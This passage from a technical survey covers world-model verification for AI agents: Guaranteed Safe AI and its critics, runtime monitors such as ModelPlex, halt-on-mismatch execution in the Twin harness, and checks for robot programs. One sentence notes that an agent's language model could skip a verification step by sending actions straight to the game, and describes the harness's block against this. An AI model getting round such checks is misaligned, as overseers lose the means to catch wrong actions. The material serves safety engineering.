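If the agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 after every action, the errors also add up over the steps, and the predicted total can be off by as much as $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 2.1 out of a possible 20 for 20 actions and 50.5 out of a possible 100 for 100 actions.

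The lemma is easy to misuse because $\epsilon$ bounds the difference at every state and action, not the average difference. If a deterministic program mispredicts even one deterministic transition, the difference there is 1, so $\epsilon$ is 1. The lemma then guarantees nothing, even if the program predicts 99% of transitions exactly. The three conditions at the start of this section are more useful for such programs.

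For learned models, the hard part is finding a reliable $\epsilon$. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) points out that current estimates of a model's error tend to be conservative and to assume that the agent keeps visiting the same kinds of places. In his example, a delivery robot has learned its way around the main corridor of a warehouse and discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that agents keep updating their error estimates for each part of the environment, so that a route like this would count as uncertified. His paper sets out a research agenda, so how well this would work is not yet known.

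### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues propose applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems that could do serious harm. A verifier would have to use a world model to show that the system's behaviour meets a safety specification, or at least put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They note that a proof covering $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1 - \epsilon)^n$, the same bound as above.

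Their definition also requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them. An over-approximating model predicts a set of possible next states, which must include the real one. A plan passes only if the specification holds whichever of these states occurs.

If a program was built without any observations of an agent walking into a locked door, it should predict that the agent may either stop or go through. The five-action plan then has several possible endings, and the check rejects it because in one of them the agent is still at (1, 2). The seven-action plan passes because it never has the agent walk into a locked door, so the agent doesn't need to know what would happen if it did.

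Aineto and Scala's complete model also includes every outcome that the evidence allows, but it lets the planner assume whichever outcome helps it. That is the right assumption for proving that no plan works. A safety guarantee, however, must hold even under the least helpful outcome.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models formally verified against the laws of physics are at level 4. The paper places probabilistic programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, and describes predictive accuracy as likely to be one of the main difficulties.

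Critics doubt that anyone can build models good enough for the most important cases. One proposed use is to ensure that DNA synthesis machines never produce anything dangerous. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the necessary model would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and that the model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

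Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to guarantee safety. She argued that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a human body. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. She accepted that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, much as the conservative planner would not pick up the key. She also pointed to monitoring during operation as a further defence.

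One critic answered in the comments that it was "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be feasible without being vacuous. Another commenter asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. A sound over-approximation always exists, since a model in which anything might happen after any action can never be wrong, but no action that matters would pass a check against that model. The disagreement is over whether a model can be broad enough to include everything that might happen and still narrow enough for useful actions to pass.

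The original paper gives two further replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This suggests that a good enough model could exist, perhaps inside the AI system itself, but not that people could inspect it or prove that it leaves nothing out.

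Ammann thinks the approach best suits fields that are scientifically well understood and have no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think it is promising for chatbots.

The largest programme to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann now directs it. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed, in early 2024, to show that frontier AI could deliver real economic impact in business-critical and safety-critical domains. The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so fast that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools and would broaden the tools instead. ARIA's 2026 update, *Safeguarded AI*, names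 cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. In both fields, engineers design the system that the model has to describe, so they know many of its rules from the start.

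## Checking again while the plan is carried out

An agent usually can't confirm before acting that its program is right about every step of a plan, but it can check each step as soon as it has taken it. In halt-on-mismatch execution, the agent predicts the next state, takes one action, compares the result with the prediction, and stops if they differ:

```python
def execute_checked(state, plan):
    for action in plan:
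        predicted = transition(deepcopy(state), action)
        observed = take_action(action)      # in the real environment
        log.append((state, action, observed))
        if observed != predicted:
            return "mismatch"
        state = observed
    return "plan completed"
```

With the program that lacks the locked-door rule, the agent would stop after the second action of the five-action plan, when the door blocks its way. It would avoid three useless actions and record what a locked door does.

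Stopping matters more when the rest of the plan could do harm. The planner chose the remaining actions for a state that the agent never reached, so their effects may be very different from the simulated ones. For example, if a robot arm fails to reach the table and the plan continues, the arm will open its gripper at the next step and drop the cup.

Rodionov's first ARC-AGI-3 agent had a helper program that worked this way, but the language model could also skip the comparison by sending actions straight to the game. Twin's harness makes this harder because, after a mismatch, it blocks further actions until the language model has repaired the program.

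Skoutnev and colleagues report that 20.1% of Twin's actions had a result that contradicted the program. These errors lowered the scores surprisingly little. The program predicted only 29% of frames exactly over the whole run of the game lp85, and only 37% in cd82, yet Twin completed every level of both games with the maximum score. Each wrong prediction used up one action and led to a repair. In tn36, 95% of the predictions were exact, but the score was only 69.7 because Twin used many actions looking for the goal, which comparing frames does little to reveal.

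The repairs also lasted. In 31 cases, a situation that the program had once mispredicted came up again, and the program predicted it correctly every time. Much of this is due to the harness's rule that a repaired program must reproduce the record of its failure, which means it will be right again if the game responds in the same way. The 31 successes are therefore good evidence that the failures were repeatable, but they only weakly support the claim that the repairs found the right general rule. Twin's 79.0% accuracy in situations it had not seen before is a better measure of that.

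An exact comparison also stops the agent for errors that don't affect the plan, such as a wrong cell in cd82's progress bar. Similarly, once the agent in the door-and-key level has opened the door, the rest of its plan works whether or not it still holds the key. Comparing only the facts that the remaining actions need would stop the agent less often, but the agent would have to rely on its own program, which may be wrong, to decide which facts those are.

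### Steps that the agent cannot take back

The comparison comes after the action, so it can't prevent the first wrong step, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner, where it gets stuck. The check before acting rejects plans that fail under the program's own rules, and the comparison reveals where those rules are wrong. Neither prevents a step that is both mispredicted and irreversible. To avoid such a step, the agent needs some reason to trust the step in advance, such as the guarantee of a conservative model.

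Tests can also take many actions even when they do no lasting harm. Skoutnev and colleagues explain that the hidden countdown on the fourth level of sc25, where Twin got stuck, forced it to test every hypothesis about the order of moves with real actions. Stopping early saves few actions if each move has its predicted effect and only the finished sequence shows whether the order was right. Four moves can come in 24 orders, so at ten actions per attempt, trying them all would take 240 actions. The countdown is also hard to put into the program, because Twin's `step` function has access to only the current frame.

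Twin spent 647 of its 701 actions in sc25 on this level. The human baseline for the level is 83 actions, and OPINE-World needed 32. Without Twin's harness, the same language model got through the level by trial and error and completed five of the game's six levels, also in 701 actions.

### Monitoring whether a machine still obeys its model

Engineers can prove that the controller of a car or an aircraft is safe in a mathematical model that combines the controller's decisions with the machine's physics. But the proof applies to the machine only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking the model's adequacy while the machine is running.

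The proof has the form

$$A \to [\alpha^*]\,S,$$

which means that if the assumptions $A$ hold at the start, the safety condition $S$ holds after every possible run of the model $\alpha$, repeated any number of times. From the same model, ModelPlex derives a monitor that compares the last measured values $x$ with the new ones $x^+$ and tests

$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+).$$

This formula is true if at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. All runs of the model are safe, so the machine is safe as long as it keeps following one of them. Suppose a quantity is now 2 and grows in the model at the rate $x^2 + x$. The formula is true if the next measurement is 3, because the quantity reaches 3 as it grows, but false if the measurement is 1.9, because no run starting at 2 leads there.

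Twin's comparison accepts exactly one next frame, whereas a ModelPlex monitor accepts any outcome the model allows. An engineer can therefore account for gusts of wind or worn brakes by writing a model with a range of possible outcomes.

The monitor also has to act early. In ordinary software it may be enough to test the critical condition itself and stop the program when it fails. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, call this fundamentally flawed for physical systems, because nobody can turn back time and try something else. Their example is a car that must stay at least one foot from other cars. A car travelling at $v = 20$ metres per second that can brake at $b = 5$ metres per second squared needs

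$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the obstacle ahead is standing still, an alarm at one foot comes almost 40 metres too late, so the monitor has to check the stopping distance instead.

The monitor can check a control decision before it reaches the brakes or the motor, and replace an unsafe one with a fallback such as braking. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this keeps the system safe if the physics then follows the model. If the physics departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only from later measurements. For this case, they prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken over when the departure began. For example, if a car meets ice that its model leaves out, the monitor can detect that the car is slowing too little, but only after the car has used up some of its stopping distance.

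Fulton and Platzer extended the approach to several candidate models. The system discards models that its observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe in every remaining model. If the road might be icy, a car would keep the stopping distance needed on ice until its own braking had ruled ice out. The guarantee still requires at least one of the candidate models to be right.

### Errors in reading the state

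All these comparisons use a recorded state, which can also be wrong. This happened even in Twin's games, where the screen arrives as exact numbers. In dc22 and tn36, the software recorded some frames while the board was still changing. When Skoutnev and colleagues later replayed the recorded actions in a fresh copy of each game, the frames stopped matching the recorded ones at action 358 of 1,218 in dc22 and at action 228 of 472 in tn36.

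In ka59, the mistake was in the learned program. It identified the player's token by finding a centre with at least four visible rim cells. When the token moved into the corner of a plus-shaped piece, only three rim cells were visible, and the program failed to detect it. Twin could detect the error because it compares the whole predicted picture with the observed one. After the mismatch, the language model lowered the threshold to three. Running the same detector on both pictures and comparing only the resulting lists of objects could have missed the error, because the token might have been absent from both lists.

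A mismatch also doesn't show where the error is. Suppose the software misreads the locked door in the door-and-key level as closed but unlocked. The agent toggles the door without the key, and nothing happens. The log now records that a closed, unlocked door didn't open. The language model might then change the program to require a key for every closed door, although the original rule was right.

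If the maximum reading error is known, the safety proof can allow for it. Mitsch and Platzer include sensor uncertainty in the model they verify. If the sensor may be wrong by up to half a metre, the car in the example has to keep a measured distance of at least 40.5 metres to be sure that the true distance is at least 40. This protects the car only while the error stays within the assumed range.

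### Testing the checks with deliberate faults

A robot that works from camera images can fail to carry out an action or misjudge whether the action worked. *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in programs that a language model writes for robot arms. The language model first writes a "code world" for the task. One function in it turns camera and depth data into named facts with units, such as how many metres a drawer is open. Another predicts what each movement should change, and a third judges progress toward the goal. The language model then writes the robot's program using the named facts.

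Once that program works, the language model adds a prediction for each subgoal. The prediction consists of a quantity to measure, the range expected after success and the range expected after the most likely failure. The result of a new observation is "pass" if the measurement falls in the first range, "fail" if it falls in the second, and "unknown" if it is missing or falls in neither. After a "fail", the robot can return to the earliest subgoal that no longer holds.

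The same language model writes the program and its checks, so a misunderstanding can affect both. In a task of putting a bowl in a drawer, the first check counted the drawer as open if it was out by more than 0.05 metres, so it passed a drawer that had been pushed back to about 0.055 metres. Wang and colleagues therefore let a verdict influence the robot only after testing it. During development they cause failures on purpose, such as dropping an object or pushing a drawer back, and count how often each verdict is right. To be used, a "pass" verdict must be right in 90% of at least five labelled cases, and a "fail" verdict in 80% of at least five.

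| Drawer counts as open above | "Pass" verdicts that were right | "Fail" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 13 of 20, not approved | none recorded |
| 0.10 m | 38 of 41, approved | 11 of 11, approved |

After the poor first result, the language model raised the threshold to 0.10 metres. In a later test, the drawer slid back to 0.055 metres while the robot was carrying the bowl. The new check failed, so the robot reopened the drawer, picked up the bowl again and put it inside. With the checks switched off, the bowl ended up on top of the closed drawer.

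The requirement for "fail" is fairly weak when there are few cases. A verdict that is right only half the time would still have a 19% chance of being right in at least four of five cases. Wang and colleagues say that the rule is for deciding which checks may act, not for estimating a probability.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in simulation with Qwen3.8-Flash, a small language model. Robot programs that the model wrote without a code world succeeded in 49.4% of attempts on 80 tasks. The table shows what the subgoal checks added to programs with a code world. The last two rows cover six of the tasks, in which the researchers disturbed the scene.

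| Disturbance | Code world only | Code world and subgoal checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| During an operation, such as a dropped object | 69% | 80% |
| After a subgoal had passed its check | 11% | 29% |

The code world accounts for most of the gain when nobody interferes, and the checks matter more when something goes wrong. In the last row, the programs with checks succeeded only 14% of the time when the researchers switched off the checks' verdicts. The improvement therefore came from acting on those verdicts rather than from extra work on the programs.

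Even so, 71% of the attempts in the last row failed. One likely reason is that only 13 of the 42 subgoal predictions in the programs for the six tasks had an approved "fail" verdict and could trigger a return to an earlier subgoal. Without deliberate faults, only one would have had such a verdict. The method also works only if the robot can repeat a subgoal, such as opening a drawer. If a step broke the bowl, the robot could not repeat it.

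### Committing only on observed facts

A plan can also fail because the agent has guessed something about the present, such as where an object is. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, February 2026) describes an agent that keeps observed facts in one store and predictions about unchecked facts in another. The agent can use the predictions to rule out candidate plans, but it may commit to a plan only if all the plan's preconditions are observed facts or follow from them.

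Suppose the task is to put a cooled apple in the microwave, and the predictor predicts with high confidence that the apple is in the fridge. The agent can drop plans that look for the apple elsewhere, but it can't commit to the fridge plan until it has seen the apple there. When the predictor's confidence is low, the agent looks straight away. Looking can require an action that changes the state, such as opening the fridge. New predictions use only observed facts, so a wrong prediction can't be used as evidence for later ones.

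For this rule Qu proves a guarantee. Let $Q$ be the set of facts that the agent has checked since the start, and let $\varepsilon_p$ be an upper limit on the probability that it recorded fact $p$ wrongly. Then

$$P(\text{the plan is feasible}) \ge 1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon_p.$$

If the agent checks six facts and each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the plan has at least a 94% chance of being feasible. Errors in the predictor don't affect this bound, but they can still make the agent discard a good plan or use extra steps.

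The guarantee assumes that the initial observations are correct, and that a plan is feasible if it passes the verifier and the recorded facts are true. The verifier simulates the plan from a description of what each action does, so errors in that description would break the second assumption. Qu expects systematic reading errors to cause extra replanning and missed plans. But if the agent always misreads one of the facts it checks, $\varepsilon_p$ is 1 for that fact and the formula guarantees nothing.

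On 134 household tasks in AlfWorld, the system succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system, a difference of less than one task. Removing the verifier raised the failure rate from 2% to 9% and the number of replanning rounds from three to six. That version dropped both the requirement for observed facts and a separate test of whether the plan's parts fit together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

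### How much checking adds

Skoutnev and colleagues compared Twin with Codex, an ordinary coding agent, using the same language model and the same connection to the games.

| | Score | Levels completed | Actions | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 93.3 | 179 of 183 | 11,614 | 2.60 billion |
| Codex without Twin's harness | 61.1 | 148 of 183 | 22,224 | 1.06 billion |

This comparison holds the language model fixed and measures the value of the whole harness. Removing the harness takes away the program world model, the test against past records, guided exploration, planning and halt-on-mismatch execution together. Any of these could account for much of the 32-point difference.

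*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) compared four versions of an agent, adding features one at a time. The first had to keep a written description of the game but no program, though it could write and run code at any time. The second also had to maintain a program world model, the third received regular prompts to simplify it, and the fourth had to reproduce past observations exactly, using a fixed program structure and supplied testing tools. Each version played the 25 public games once with each language model and effort setting shown. The last two rows come from a follow-up with an updated agent.

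| Language model and effort | Text only | Program added | Simplification added | Verification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | – | – | 98.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | – | – | 98.77 |

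The version with verification ranked first every time, but its lead over the next best was sometimes under two points, and a single game can change the average by more than that. In one game with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verified agent scored 4.76 while the version with only simplification scored 100, which alone changes the average by 3.8 points. Requiring a program without verification lowered the score in three of four settings.

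With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent also completed all 183 levels, including those of sc25. The verified agent needed fewer actions, 7,758 compared with 10,111, but used about 3.4 times as much computation by Rodionov's weighted token count. The saving in actions justifies the extra computation when real actions are risky or expensive, but not when they are safe and cheap. Rodionov warns that this language model came out after the games became public and may have been trained on material about them, although Skoutnev and colleagues give its training cutoff as February 2026, a month before the games' release.

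The text-only agent's 95.97 is also higher than Twin's 93.3 with the same language model. The two agents had different prompts and different limits on their actions, so the scores don't show which design is better. But they suggest that, even without a program world model, better prompts and record-keeping could have closed much of the gap between plain Codex and Twin.

Neither study isolates the effect of stopping a plan when a prediction fails. Rodionov's verified agent had a tool for this in its workspace, but no prompt mentioned it, so his comparison is about testing the program against past records. Measuring the effect of stopping would require two agents with the same program and planner, only one of which stops when a prediction fails.
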